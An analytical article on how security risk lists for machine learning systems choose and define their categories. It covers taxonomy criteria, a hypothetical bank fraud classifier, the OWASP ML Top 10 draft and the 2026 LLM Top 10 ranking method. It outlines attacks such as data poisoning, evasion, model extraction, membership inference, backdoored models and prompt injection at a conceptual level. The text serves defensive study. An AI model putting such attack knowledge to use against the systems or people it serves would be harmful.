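# Which Risks Belong in Security Lists for Machine Learning Systems, and How They Are Chosen

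## What a security risk list is and what makes a good category

A security risk list is a published document that names the ways a type of computer system can be harmed, so that people who build, buy or test such systems know what to guard against. Security organisations have long issued these lists for web applications and software in general, and several now cover machine learning systems. Here, a machine learning system means a trained model together with its data, its software, the people who operate it and the decisions it drives. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that most industrial uses of AI still involve predictive AI, meaning models that classify, score or forecast, such as spam filters and fraud detectors. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code,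 came into wide use later.

Each entry in a security risk list is a category with a name, a definition and a boundary. Whoever chooses the categories has to decide which risks to include, what evidence to require, and whether a risk must involve an attacker. The last question is less settled than the word "security" suggests, because a model can do much the same damage when nobody intends harm as when a criminal deceives it.

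### Ranked lists, catalogues and taxonomies

The shortest form is the ranked list, usually a top ten. The best-known example is *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an international security organisation. This eighth edition runs from Broken Access Control (users reaching data or functions they have no right to) down to Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions. OWASP describes it as an awareness document for developers and recommends it to companies as a first step towards secure code. A short, clearly ordered list with little detail helps a team with limited attention decide what to learn, test or fix first.

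A catalogue has no fixed length and no order of importance. One example is ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. According to *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), MITRE arranges it by tactics (what attackers want) and techniques (how they get it), with links to documented cases. The typical reader is a security professional, such as a red team member planning a mock attack on their employer's model, or an analyst checking whether anyone has seen an odd log entry before. These readers look up the entries they need, so a catalogue of a hundred entries is only slightly harder to use than one of ten.

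A taxonomy divides its subject into categories by stated criteria. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage of the model's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They write for people who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems, and they hope to give those who write later standards a common language. People usually consult a taxonomy to decide where a new attack or draft requirement belongs and what else resembles it.

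The forms support different decisions, so criticism that compares them needs some care. Kiribuchi and colleagues praise OWASP's list for language-model applications as clear and practical, but fault it for giving little insight into what attackers can do. They call NIST's taxonomy thorough but complex. Both criticisms partly fault a document for lacking the strengths of a different form.

### The basic terms, on a bank's fraud classifier

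Suppose a bank runs a classifier that scores every outgoing payment from 0 to 100 for likely fraud. When a score passes 90, the software immediately freezes the customer's account. A human reviewer looks at each freeze the next working day and confirms or lifts it. For a sample of payments, the bank also asks the customer whether they made the payment. Once a month, it retrains the classifier on those answers and the reviewer's decisions. Partner shops can query a payment's score before they ship goods.

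| Term | Meaning | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A circumstance or event that could cause harm | A fraud ring wants to move stolen money |
| Weakness | A type of flaw in design, code or operation that can lead to harm | Training on labels that outsiders can supply |
| Vulnerability | An instance of a weakness in a particular product | This bank's retraining accepts answers from accounts that customers opened the day before |
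| Attack technique | A way in which an adversary reaches a goal | The ring opens accounts, makes payments in the pattern of its frauds and confirms each one as genuine |
| Control | A measure that prevents, detects or limits harm | The reviewer |
| Impact | The harm that results | Victims lose their savings |
| Incident | A real event in which a system did harm or came under attack | The weekend on which 300 fraudulent payments went through |

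Weakness and vulnerability are the terms people confuse most easily. A vulnerability is in a particular product and can be patched there, so a list meant for a whole industry can only name weaknesses or groups of them. MITRE's *Weaknesses in OWASP Top Ten RC1 (2025)*, which sorts entries from MITRE's weakness catalogue under OWASP's headings, defines a category as a group of weaknesses with a common characteristic, not a weakness itself. MITRE calls weaknesses a chain when an attacker must reach them one after another before there is anything to exploit. The bank has something close to a chain, because outsiders can shape the labels and the reviewer sees only frozen accounts, never the payments that the model let through. The control therefore catches false alarms but does nothing to stop the ring.

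A list should also separate techniques from impacts, because one technique can have several impacts and several techniques can lead to the same one. Kiribuchi and colleagues do this by linking eleven types of attack to impacts such as information leakage, system compromise and resource exhaustion. If the bank's risk register had one entry for "poisoned training data" and another for "financial loss", the lost weekend would belong under both.

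### Five attacks on models

In an evasion attack, an attacker alters an input to a trained model while the model is in use so that the model misclassifies it. A thief might split one large transfer into many small ones to keep every score under the threshold of 90. Real attacks can be just as crude. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing an optimal change.

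Poisoning happens earlier, during training, when the adversary tampers with the data or the model itself. The ring that confirms its own payments is poisoning the bank's classifier. Vassilev and colleagues report that around 2016 attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. They note that this and similar attacks relied on the models' owners continuing to update them with new data.

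Model extraction means querying a model to learn its architecture or parameters, or to build a copy that behaves much like it. A dishonest shop could try this through the bank's scoring service. The thief often wants the copy in order to practise evasions on it without alerting the bank.

Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. One widely used method measures the model's error on that record. Training reduces a model's error on the records it was trained on, so an unusually low error suggests that the record was one of them. Membership alone can reveal private information. If the training data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, for example, learning that a person's record was included reveals that they have the disease.

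Model inversion uses a model to infer what its training data looked like. It produces a representative example of a class, such as an image similar to those in the training set, rather than an actual training record. At the bank, it might produce a profile of the customers the classifier treats as fraudulent. Vassilev and colleagues place it under data reconstruction.

Membership inference, inversion and extraction all obtain secret information from a deployed model, but they should not share one entry because the same control does not cover them all. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an algorithm's output can reveal about any single record, protects against membership inference and data reconstruction. It gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the data and not the model. A bank with a single entry called "privacy attacks" could adopt differential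 privacy and wrongly think it had dealt with all three.

### Six requirements for a classification

The trouble with categories is older than machine learning. Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, wanted to combine incident reports from many organisations and found that each organisation used its own words. They refined their scheme on incidents from the files of the CERT Coordination Center, an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, for the years 1989 to 1997. They judged their own classification and earlier ones by six requirements, which they credit to a 1994 textbook by Edward Amoroso:

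- mutually exclusive: whatever fits one category fits no other;
- exhaustive: the categories together cover every possibility;
- unambiguous: the definitions are precise enough to leave no doubt about where something goes;
- repeatable: anyone who repeats the classification gets the same result;
- accepted: the categories are logical and intuitive enough for general approval;
- useful: the classification gives insight into the field.

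Plain lists of terms do badly by this standard because their entries overlap. Howard and Longstaff point out that one list of 24 terms includes both viruses and logic bombs (code that lies dormant until some condition sets it off), even though a virus may contain a logic bomb. Sharper definitions would not fix the overlap, since real attackers combine several methods in one attack. Schemes that sort attacks by result, such as corruption, leakage and denial, mostly avoid the problem but give the reader very little information.

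Peter Neumann and Donald Parker derived eight types of misuse from actual cases. Howard and Longstaff grant that a careful list of this sort could meet the first four requirements, but they doubt that it would win acceptance, because the eight types have no obvious connection. Amoroso had the same worry, though he conceded that a list based on real events is hard to dispute. Compilers of machine learning lists face the same tension between basing categories on evidence and making them fit together clearly.

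Howard and Longstaff stopped classifying whole attacks by a single label. In their taxonomy, an attacker uses a tool to exploit a vulnerability, performs an action on a target and obtains an unauthorised result, in pursuit of an objective. Each of these seven elements is a column with a short set of values, and an attack is a path across the columns. Some values still overlapped, because a toolkit contains scripts and a script contains commands, so they classified by the most sophisticated tool involved. This tie-breaking rule, rather than the nature of attacks, made the categories exclusive. They also warn that any taxonomy only approximates reality and will fall short on some of the six criteria.

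Each item in a security taxonomy should have only one place. *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (1996) models this on biology, where each species has a single position in a hierarchy that runs from kingdom down to genus. The paper's goals for a security taxonomy are to help designers anticipate flaws and to help monitors detect attempts to exploit them. Having one place for each item also matters for statistics, because if two analysts file the same attack under different headings, their counts can't be added together, and a ranking based on those counts will be unreliable.

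The categories in NIST's taxonomy overlap slightly. Kiribuchi and colleagues complain that model poisoning has three identifiers there, for attacks on availability, attacks on integrity and attacks through suppliers. The repetition helps readers who want to know what could take a service down, but it is a nuisance for those who want to count poisoning cases. Kiribuchi and colleagues sort by technical method instead to avoid overlaps, but some remain. They list model extraction and Rowhammer (a way of disturbing memory chips) as separate attacks, although their own comparison table matches both to NIST's entry for model extraction. An attack that uses Rowhammer to recover a model's parameters would fit either category.

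### What a top ten gives up

A top ten list does not meet the requirement of exhaustiveness, because its compilers fixed the number of entries before they looked at the risks. Frederick Cohen, whom Howard and Longstaff quote, argued that even an unlimited list could not be complete, because the number of things that can go wrong with information systems is potentially infinite. According to *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*, a news article on the 2025 edition, OWASP left weak application resilience, memory management failures and inappropriate trust in AI-generated code just outside the ten, in a section on next steps. A risk's absence from a top ten is therefore poor evidence that the risk is small.

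The categories usually aren't mutually exclusive either. In the introduction to *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks*, OWASP concedes that software is so complex that ten categories without some overlap are basically impossible. It also tries to name root causes rather than symptoms, which probably increases the overlap, because a single break-in can have several root causes. For example, an application vulnerable to Injection (slipping commands into a program through its input) may well also belong under Insecure Design, another category on the list.

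Overlap between categories hardly matters to a developer who wants to know what to study. It matters more when a publisher claims that the list's order reflects data, because a category's position then depends on how the compilers assigned events that fit two categories. A top ten can still satisfy the other four requirements, and a published rule for choosing between categories when an event fits two, like the one Howard and Longstaff adopted for tools, would solve many of the problems overlap causes.

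### Whether a threat needs an attacker

Security has always covered flaws introduced by accident. A taxonomy by Carl Landwehr and colleagues, which Howard and Longstaff review, separates flaws that somebody planted from those that a programmer left inadvertently, and an attacker can exploit either kind. People disagree about whether security also covers harm triggered by accident rather than by an attacker.

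Howard and Longstaff define an attack as a series of intentional steps and an incident as a group of attacks, so both definitions exclude events without an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in design and implementation can make AI systems fail without an adversary, for example through inaccuracy, but they also leave such flaws out of scope.

NIST, which published the report, defines a threat more broadly in its general glossary, as any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system by unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or denial of service. Its entry for *threat source* covers situations that may accidentally trigger a vulnerability, and one definition there mentions natural disaster, technical failure and human error. Rolling Thunder Security's summary of NIST's risk assessment guide lists four types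 of threat source: adversarial, which involves an attacker, and accidental, structural and environmental, which do not.

The bank example can test how much the wider definitions cover. Suppose a large landlord moves its rent account to another bank. On the first of the month, thousands of tenants pay an unfamiliar recipient within a few hours. The classifier labels the payments a scam, and the software freezes 4,000 accounts. Faced with so many cases, the reviewer confirms them in bulk. Nobody attacked the system, but the landlord's move is still a circumstance with the potential for harm. Customers who cannot reach their money have suffered something like a denial of service, although Howard and Longstaff reserve that term for intentional acts.

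It is harder to find the vulnerability that the move triggered. Howard and Longstaff define a vulnerability as a weakness that allows unauthorised action, and "unauthorised" as not approved by the owner or administrator. The bank had approved the rule that freezes any account with a score above 90, so all 4,000 freezes had its approval, even though it wanted almost none of them. Whether a case like this belongs in a security list depends largely on whether "authorised" means what the operators permitted the system to do or what they intended it to do.

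## How contributors chose the OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10

OWASP has a top ten for machine learning as well as its older list for web applications. OWASP's *Charter* for the machine learning project expressly includes non-adversarial scenarios, so the list could cover a case like the 4,000 accounts that the bank froze by mistake. But each of the ten entries describes something an attacker does. OWASP has published who wrote the entries but very little about how they chose them.

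### From a planned top five to a draft top ten

OWASP volunteers led by Talal Albacha first set out to write such a list in 2017, under the name Top 5 Machine Learning Risks. The team worried mostly about predictive AI, particularly that adversaries could interfere with the learning phase of systems for fraud detection, anomaly detection and behavioural analysis. OWASP planned for the team to write a draft each year, collect responses from the community, validate the list at a conference and release a final version. The project news on OWASP's archived wiki lists a webinar in September 2017 and two meetings in early 2018, then ends with an empty entry for June 2018, and the project page never named the five risks.

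Sagar Bhure and Shain Singh contributed the initial version of the current list, according to OWASP's repository for the project, and Rob van der Veer joined them as a lead author. In draft release v0.3, OWASP (2023) credits ten contributors, none of whom is among the named contributors to the earlier Top 5 project. The draft doesn't mention that project either, so the two are probably unrelated apart from their subject.

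The list is still a draft. OWASP last edited the front page of the project's wiki on 24 August 2023 (OWASP, 2023), and in July 2026 its project page still carried a notice that the work was in draft and "being modified frequently". The changes seem to have been small. In May 2026, OWASP's Japanese translation had the same ten entries as v0.3, all with 2023 in their identifiers. Only one had been renamed, from "AI Supply Chain Attacks" to "ML Supply Chain Attacks".

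Anyone can suggest a change through a form that opens an issue on GitHub, where volunteers maintain the list. Ecosyste.ms' *OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10 Project*, a page in an index of code repositories, shows 49 open issues as of around 2024. If any of them proposed an entry on autonomy or human oversight, it had not made the list by 2026.

The charter requires project leaders to follow OWASP's policies and contributors to follow its code of conduct. Its stated goal is a high-quality document reviewed by industry peers. Neither the charter nor the draft records a vote, a dataset of incidents or a threshold for including a risk. An outsider therefore can't check why model inversion is on the list or which risk narrowly missed it, though the contributors may have debated every entry carefully.

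Some readers still treat the selection as a finding. Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* (2023) presents the ten as the most common vulnerabilities in machine learning. FINOS's *OWASP ML Security Top 10*, part of an AI governance framework for the finance industry, describes them as the ten most critical. The contributors claim less, promising an overview of the top ten issues, and one version of OWASP's repository front page describes the aim as a standard awareness document.

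### The ten entries and their scores

Each entry has a definition, some preventive measures, one or two attack scenarios and a small chart of risk factors. The examples below come from OWASP, and none involves a language model. The last three columns give the charts' scores and OWASP's verbal grades.

| Entry | What the attacker does | Example | Exploitability | Detectability | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
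| ML01 Input Manipulation Attack | Alters input data to mislead the model | Changes a photo of a cat slightly so that a classifier takes it for a dog | 5, easy | 3, moderate | 5, difficult |
| ML02 Data Poisoning Attack | Manipulates the training data | Adds wrongly labelled traffic to the training set of a network classifier | 3, moderate | 2, difficult | 4, moderate |
| ML03 Model Inversion Attack | Reverse-engineers the model to extract information | Recovers personal details from a company's face recogniser | 4, moderate | 2, difficult | 4, moderate |
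| ML04 Membership Inference Attack | Manipulates the training data so that the model exposes sensitive information | Finds out whether someone's financial record was in a training set | 4, moderate | 3, moderate | 4, moderate |
| ML05 Model Theft | Gains access to the model's parameters | Reverse-engineers a competitor's model | 4, moderate | 3, moderate | 4, moderate |
| ML06 AI Supply Chain Attacks | Modifies or replaces a library, a model or its data | Uploads a tampered version of NumPy, a numerical library, to a public repository | 5, easy | 5, easy | 4, moderate |
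| ML07 Transfer Learning Attack | Trains a model on one task and fine-tunes it on another so that it misbehaves | Gets a model trained on manipulated faces into a security firm's identity check | 5, easy | 1, difficult | 5, difficult |
| ML08 Model Skewing | Manipulates the distribution of the training data | Sends false feedback about past loans to a lender's credit model | 5, easy | 2, difficult | 5, difficult |
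| ML09 Output Integrity Attack | Modifies the model's output | Changes the diagnoses that a hospital's model produces | 5, easy | 3, moderate | 3, moderate |
| ML10 Model Poisoning | Manipulates the model's parameters | Makes a bank's cheque reader take a 5 for a 2 | 5, easy | 3, moderate | 3, moderate |

Exploitability is how easily an attacker can carry out the attack. Detectability, judging by the comments in the charts, is how easily the defender can notice it. The third score is confusing. Its heading is "Impact", and OWASP's *ML08:2023 モデル歪曲 (Model Skewing)*, the Japanese version of one entry, calls it technical impact. Yet its grades run from moderate to difficult, and the comment for ML01 is that the attack requires knowledge of deep learning and image processing, which describes the attacker's effort rather than the victim's loss. This is also hard to reconcile with the exploitability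 score, since the same attack is rated both easy to exploit and technically difficult. Two further scores cover how specific the risk is to the application and to operations, but the draft has no key to explain whether a high number is good or bad.

The scores can't have produced the order of the list. ML07 is the hardest entry to detect, and no entry is easier to exploit or has a higher technical score. If the technical score means impact, ML07 should come first however the scores are weighted, but it comes seventh. If detectability instead means how easily an attacker can find the flaw, ML06 should rank above ML02 through ML05. If the technical score means the attacker's effort, ML09 and ML10 should both outrank ML01, because they match it on exploitability and detectability and require less effort.

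OWASP warns beside every chart that the numbers are only a sample for one scenario and that the actual risk depends on the system. The warning is sensible, because the same attack can do very different amounts of harm. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment on a linear model in a medical setting, where malicious samples making up 8% of the training set led to incorrect dosages for half of the patients. In a film recommender, the same share of bad data might only lead to poor recommendations. But if the scores hold only for one scenario, they can't justify a ranking for the whole industry, and OWASP has published no other basis for it.

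### Where the entries overlap

The fraud ring that opened accounts at the bank and confirmed its own payments as genuine fits two entries in the OWASP list. OWASP defines data poisoning as manipulating the training data and model skewing as manipulating the distribution of the training data, and the ring did both. Adding examples to a dataset nearly always changes its distribution, so under these definitions almost any poisoning attack is also a skewing attack.

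The scenarios separate the two entries better than the definitions do. In the spam-filter scenario for ML02, the attacker breaks into the data store or bribes the people who label emails. In the loan scenario for ML08, the attacker sends false feedback to a system in operation. This difference matters to a defender because encrypting the stored data would do nothing against the ring, whose members are customers answering the bank's own question. Digital signatures, which OWASP suggests for feedback data, wouldn't help either, because each answer really did come from the account holder. The bank would have to look for odd patterns in the answers or give less weight to new accounts. If OWASP defined skewing as poisoning through the feedback loop, the entry would be narrower and have its own controls, though skewing would still be a kind of data poisoning.

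Supply chain attacks and transfer learning attacks overlap in a similar way. Suppose the security firm downloads a face recogniser from a public repository and fine-tunes it on photos of its own staff. The publisher has trained the model to accept one particular stranger, and it still does so after the fine-tuning. This event fits both entries, because the attack reaches the firm through the supply chain and works through transfer learning. Checking the publisher's signature, one of OWASP's measures for ML06, shows whether someone has altered the file since it was signed, but the firm has to test the model's behaviour to find out whether the publisher was dishonest from the start. Listing tampering and dishonest publishers separately would show the firm which check it needs, but OWASP doesn't divide the entries that way.

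Model poisoning overlaps with all of these. In OWASP's cheque-reader scenario, the attacker changes the parameters either by editing them or by altering images in the training set, and the second method is data poisoning by OWASP's definition. Because training derives the parameters from the data, poisoning the data also changes the parameters. The definition of model poisoning therefore needs the word "directly" to exclude data poisoning. Even with that word, an attacker who edits a model's parameters before the bank downloads it also carries out a supply chain attack.

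Two of the privacy entries have worse problems. Membership inference normally requires no tampering, but OWASP defines it as an attack in which someone manipulates the training data, which would make it another form of poisoning. In the accompanying scenario, the attacker obtains a set of financial records, trains a model on them and then queries the model to learn whose records were in the set, even though someone who holds the records has no need to infer this. In one of the model inversion scenarios, an advertiser makes automated clicks look human to get past a bot detector, which is input manipulation. A peer reviewer would probably have caught these mistakes, so the review that the charter promises can't have progressed far by v0.3.

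### Non-adversarial scenarios in a list of attacks

Seven of the ten names contain the word "attack", and all ten definitions mention an attack or an attacker. The charter promised to cover non-adversarial scenarios too, but these appear mainly in the risk charts, in a column for the underlying weakness. That column lists failings such as missing data validation, poor access control, insufficient logging and a lack of backups. These failings fit the charter's own example of a non-adversarial scenario, "security hygiene" in engineering and operations, and perhaps the contributors never meant more than that by the phrase. If so, a missing backup is in the list because an adversary might later benefit from it, though none is involved in the failing itself.

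ML08 goes a little further, describing a weakness that can arise without an attacker. The weakness is a model's inability to reflect the underlying distribution of the training data, and OWASP names three possible causes: biased data, incorrect sampling and manipulation by an attacker. This fits the bank's mass freeze reasonably well, since the classifier took an unfamiliar but innocent pattern of payments for a scam. However, ML08's definition excludes the freeze because nobody manipulated anything.

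Widening the definition would cover the classifier's mistake but not the automatic freezes or the reviewer's bulk approval, which were also necessary for the harm to occur. OWASP recommends monitoring under several entries, and under ML08 it recommends comparing predictions with actual outcomes. That comparison would have exposed the error, but only after customers had lost access to their money. No entry includes human approval of a decision before software acts on it, so a builder could follow the whole list and still freeze the same 4,000 accounts.

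### How the order compares with practice

Practitioner surveys offer a rough check on the list, though the best known were published before it. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) cites interviews at 28 organisations whose largest concern was poisoning. Two years earlier, *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* named data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion as the three most common attacks reported in practice. OWASP places data poisoning second, model inversion third and model stealing fifth, with input manipulation, which is not among the three, in first place.

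*Machine Learning Security in Industry* reports a quantitative survey that gives better support for input manipulation, since practitioners had encountered both evasion and poisoning. It also cites 15 earlier interviews that found rudimentary attacks on AI in the wild. But practitioners seemed to worry less about attacks on models than about conventional security threats, such as botnets and stolen computing resources, organisational problems, privacy and "benign" machine learning problems, meaning those that nobody caused on purpose. If contributors had started from practitioners' concerns, they might well have included a failure that involves no attacker.

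Respondents' knowledge of attacks limits how reliable these answers are. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* cites another study in which 83 participants showed low awareness of machine learning security overall. People who don't know what poisoning looks like will under-report it, and they may fear it more or less than they should.

*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) tests whether the conditions that researchers assume for attacks exist in real companies. It covers poisoning, backdoors (hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers), evasion, model stealing, membership inference and property inference (working out general facts about the training data). All six are relevant in practice, but researchers often assume that attackers can do more than is realistic. For poisoning, they assume access to a large fraction of the training data. For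 model stealing, and for evasion without inside knowledge of the model, they assume an impractical number of queries. OWASP's grade of "easy" for input manipulation is therefore plausible for a crude trick, such as blurring a logo on a phishing page, but doubtful for an attack that needs a long series of queries. OWASP's list has no entry for property inference, and the study does not cover transfer learning attacks, model skewing or output tampering.

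More recent evidence doesn't settle the order of the risks. The questionnaire in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) includes a question on whether respondents have encountered a machine learning security issue during a project. The answers could show how common such issues are overall, but ranking the risks would require a separate answer for each one.

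Vulnerability reports are a more direct source than opinions. *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories* (Ayala and Garcia, 2025) draws on 6,427 reports, covering both AI projects and other software, from huntr, a programme that pays people for finding flaws in open-source software. The most common weakness in the AI projects was path traversal, in which an attacker tricks a program into opening files outside the folder it should use. It made up 11.3% of vulnerabilities, followed by improper access control (7.6%), denial of service (5.9%), operating-system command injection (5.5%) and stored cross-site scripting (4.2%), which means planting code in a web page for other users' browsers to run. Ayala and Garcia conclude from these preliminary results that real vulnerabilities differ from what OWASP's list suggests.

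This evidence against the list is weaker than it looks, because bug hunters on huntr examine a package's code. They don't see a bank's training labels, so they could never report the fraud ring, however common such rings were. The reports do show a gap in ML06, which OWASP defines as an attacker modifying or replacing a component. That definition excludes a path traversal flaw that a library's programmers left by accident, even though the entry's advice to keep packages up to date would protect against it.

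Another difficulty with basing the next edition on vulnerability records is that the US National Vulnerability Database is incomplete. Ayala and Garcia found that it lacked 44.4% of the AI vulnerabilities in the sample that had a CVE identifier (a public reference number for a known vulnerability), so a ranking based on that database alone would leave many out.

### How the OWASP AI Exchange sorts threats

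Rob van der Veer, the third lead author of the draft, also founded a separate OWASP project in 2022, now called the AI Exchange. More than 170 authors maintain its guidance, which runs to over 300 pages and covers all kinds of AI, including models as simple as linear regression. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* contrasts this comprehensive guidance with a top ten, which it describes as "more for awareness". The Exchange does not rank threats. Readers answer questions about their system to find out which ones apply.

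The Exchange sorts threats first by where the attack occurs. Development-time threats arise while a team obtains data and trains or obtains the model. Input threats come from people sending inputs to the finished model and reading its outputs. The remaining threats reach the running system by other means, such as a break-in. A matrix then combines the place of attack with the asset harmed, such as the confidentiality of training data or the integrity of the model's behaviour.

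This separates most of the cases that OWASP's top ten combines. In the cheque-reader example, altering the training images is data poisoning. The matrix has one row for editing the parameters in the development environment and another for editing them in the running system. The face recogniser from a dishonest publisher comes under supply-chain model poisoning. Transfer learning attacks and model skewing have no rows of their own.

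Some attacks still span more than one place. A thief might steal a model from a development environment, practise on the copy and then send manipulated inputs to the deployed system. The Exchange treats this as several threats in one attack, because each step happens somewhere different and needs its own defence.

The fraud ring is harder to classify. OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* lists two attack surfaces for this stage, the engineering environment and the supply chain. The ring never entered the bank's engineering environment, and customers aren't typical suppliers. But the bank trains on their answers, so the attack fits most naturally under data poisoning. Sorting attacks by where they occur gives a clear result here only if "supply chain" includes everyone whose behaviour ends up in the training data.

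The Exchange lists human oversight as a control, not a threat. It groups oversight with other measures that limit what a model can do, such as least model privilege, which means giving a model only the permissions its task requires. The Exchange justifies these limits on the grounds that a model can make a mistake by accident or because someone has misled it. Human oversight therefore covers the mass freeze as well as an attack.

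OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* distinguishes risks to AI, such as security risks, from risks by AI, such as threats to fairness and safety, and assigns the second kind to an organisation's wider AI governance. By that distinction, the mass freeze is a risk by AI. But the same guidance includes "intended model behaviour" among the assets that a security programme should protect, and the bank never intended to lock out thousands of tenants. The Exchange therefore includes the asset that was damaged and a control that could have prevented the freeze, but its matrix lists only attacks as threats to the integrity of a model's behaviour.

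The Exchange treats greater autonomy similarly, as a reason for stronger oversight and tighter permissions rather than as a separate set of threats. It calls a system agentic if a model's output can trigger actions without human approval for each one. Its mildest example is a camera that opens a door, and the bank's classifier also meets the definition when it freezes an account. Whether or not a missing control could be a category of its own, not listing it as one affects what readers find. The Exchange's short table of general risks and their controls lists oversight only under manipulated model behaviour, so a bank that expected no manipulation could easily miss it.

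## How OWASP checked its 2026 language-model list against incident records

OWASP has published no data behind its machine learning list, but its web application list has long combined test results with opinion. In 2026, its list for language-model applications drew on incident records for the first time.

### Test data and a survey in the web application list

For the 2021 and 2025 editions of the web application list, OWASP took most categories from data supplied by organisations that test software for flaws, and two from a community survey. In 2021, OWASP asked these organisations how many applications they had tested and in how many they had found each weakness at least once. Both numbers matter. If testers find one weakness in 500 of 10,000 applications and another in 40 of 200, the first has the higher count, but the second affects a much larger share of the applications tested, 20%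 compared with 5%.

OWASP left room for the survey because test data describe the past. Researchers need time to understand a new kind of flaw, and toolmakers need more time to automate a test for it, so a flaw may be years old before there are many results. Other flaws are hard to test for at any age, such as missing logging and monitoring, a category in both editions. An outside tester usually can't see whether an alarm reaches anybody. OWASP accepts that the data will always under-represent this category, and survey respondents voted to include it.

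This category describes a missing control, whereas most other categories on the list describe ways for attackers to get in. A missing log harms nobody by itself, but without it staff notice a break-in late or never. OWASP therefore already treats failure to notice a break-in as a security risk for web applications, based mainly on practitioners' judgement.

### The 2026 method

Earlier editions of OWASP's language-model list relied only on judgement, with hundreds of practitioners voting on each one, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*. For the August 2026 edition, the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. ReversingLabs, a software security company, quotes the project's founder, Steve Wilson, as saying that the team built classifiers to read the records and found 6,639 with enough detail to sort.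 The vote then carried three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one-quarter.

Data supply most of the categories in the web application list, and opinion supplies the rest. The language-model project relies mainly on opinion and gives data a smaller role. Its leads argue that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data shouldn't overturn practitioners' judgement. That is a good reason for caution in a first attempt, but it would justify giving the data a weight of 10% or 40% about as well as 25%.

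The table shows the result. Its last column gives each entry's place in OWASP's diagram of an attack. In that diagram, as DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes it, an attack starts at an entry point, an amplifier makes it worse, and the impact is the final harm.

| 2026 | 2025 | Entry | What goes wrong | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt Injection | An input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | Entry point |
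| 2 | 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | The system exposes confidential data | Impact |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive Agency | A system with too many functions or permissions, or too much autonomy, does damage | Amplifier |
| 4 | 3 | Supply Chain | A model, dataset or software package from outside is unsafe | Entry point |
| 5 | 4 | Data and Model Poisoning | Somebody corrupts the data a model learns from or looks up | Entry point |
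| 6 | 10 | Unbounded Consumption | Unlimited use of the model exhausts a service or a budget | Impact |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A person or program acts on false but credible output | Impact |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden Context Exposure | Outsiders learn the instructions or other text that the model receives out of users' sight | Amplifier |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in the model's document search let outsiders plant or extract content | Amplifier |
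| 10 | 5 | Improper Output Handling | Other software uses the model's output unchecked | Amplifier |

The 2026 list keeps all ten entries from 2025, although OWASP broadened System Prompt Leakage and renamed it Hidden Context Exposure. The incident data therefore changed only the order of the list. OWASP seems to have considered other candidates. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports OWASP's statement that prompt injection would miss the top ten if raw incidents alone decided the ranking. That would require at least ten other risks to have had more incidents, but the list has room for only nine besides prompt injection. OWASP therefore left out at least one risk with more recorded incidents than prompt injection, which ranks first. The published summaries of the method don't name that risk.

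### Why the weights alone don't explain first place

The simplest way to combine a vote with incident data is to take a weighted average of each risk's two ranks. Suppose prompt injection came first in the vote and twelfth by incidents. With the vote weighted at 0.75 and incidents at 0.25, its score would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75. Lower scores are better, so a risk that came second on both would score 2 and rank above prompt injection.

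Sensitive information disclosure probably was such a risk. It finished second, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's reading of the report, calls it the one entry where the vote and the incident data fully agree. Prompt injection missed the top ten in the incident data, so it ranked eleventh or lower, possibly but not certainly twelfth. The exact rank makes little difference, because even eleventh place would give it a score of 3.5, and it would have needed fourth place or better to beat a score of 2. Cyber Security News gives the vote's share as "roughly" 75%, but the imprecision doesn't matter, because the vote would have needed more than 90% of the weight to keep prompt injection first.

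OWASP therefore cannot have only averaged the ranks. It may have averaged scores, which reflect how far one risk leads another. On a scale from 0 to 1, a risk with full marks in the vote and none for incidents gets 0.75. If disclosure scored 0.9 for incidents, it would still rank lower if its vote score was below 0.7. Prompt injection could then have come first by the formula alone, if voters strongly preferred it.

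The project may also have ranked risks in tiers. Help Net Security and ReversingLabs report that a quarter of the weight was enough to move an entry by a tier when opinion and evidence differed sharply. If the top two entries shared a tier, the vote could have settled their order. Neither account gives the size of a tier, and the entry with one of the sharpest differences didn't move.

Or the leads may have made an exception because they thought the incident count was misleading. Invicti suggests something like this when it calls OWASP's explanation for the low count the main reason prompt injection held first place. ReversingLabs instead reports that the balance between vote and data determines every final ranking, which would fit averaged scores or tiers. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because if a formula determined every ranking, the explanation for the low count would not have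 affected prompt injection's place. Neither account gives the formula, so they don't settle which rule OWASP used.

Misinformation's position is easier to explain. Voters ranked it near the bottom, while incidents put it near the top. If those ranks were tenth and first, their weighted average would be 7.75, close to its actual seventh place. The choice of weights matters a good deal, because with these assumed ranks, misinformation would overtake prompt injection if the vote's weight fell below 55%.

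### Testing the defense effect

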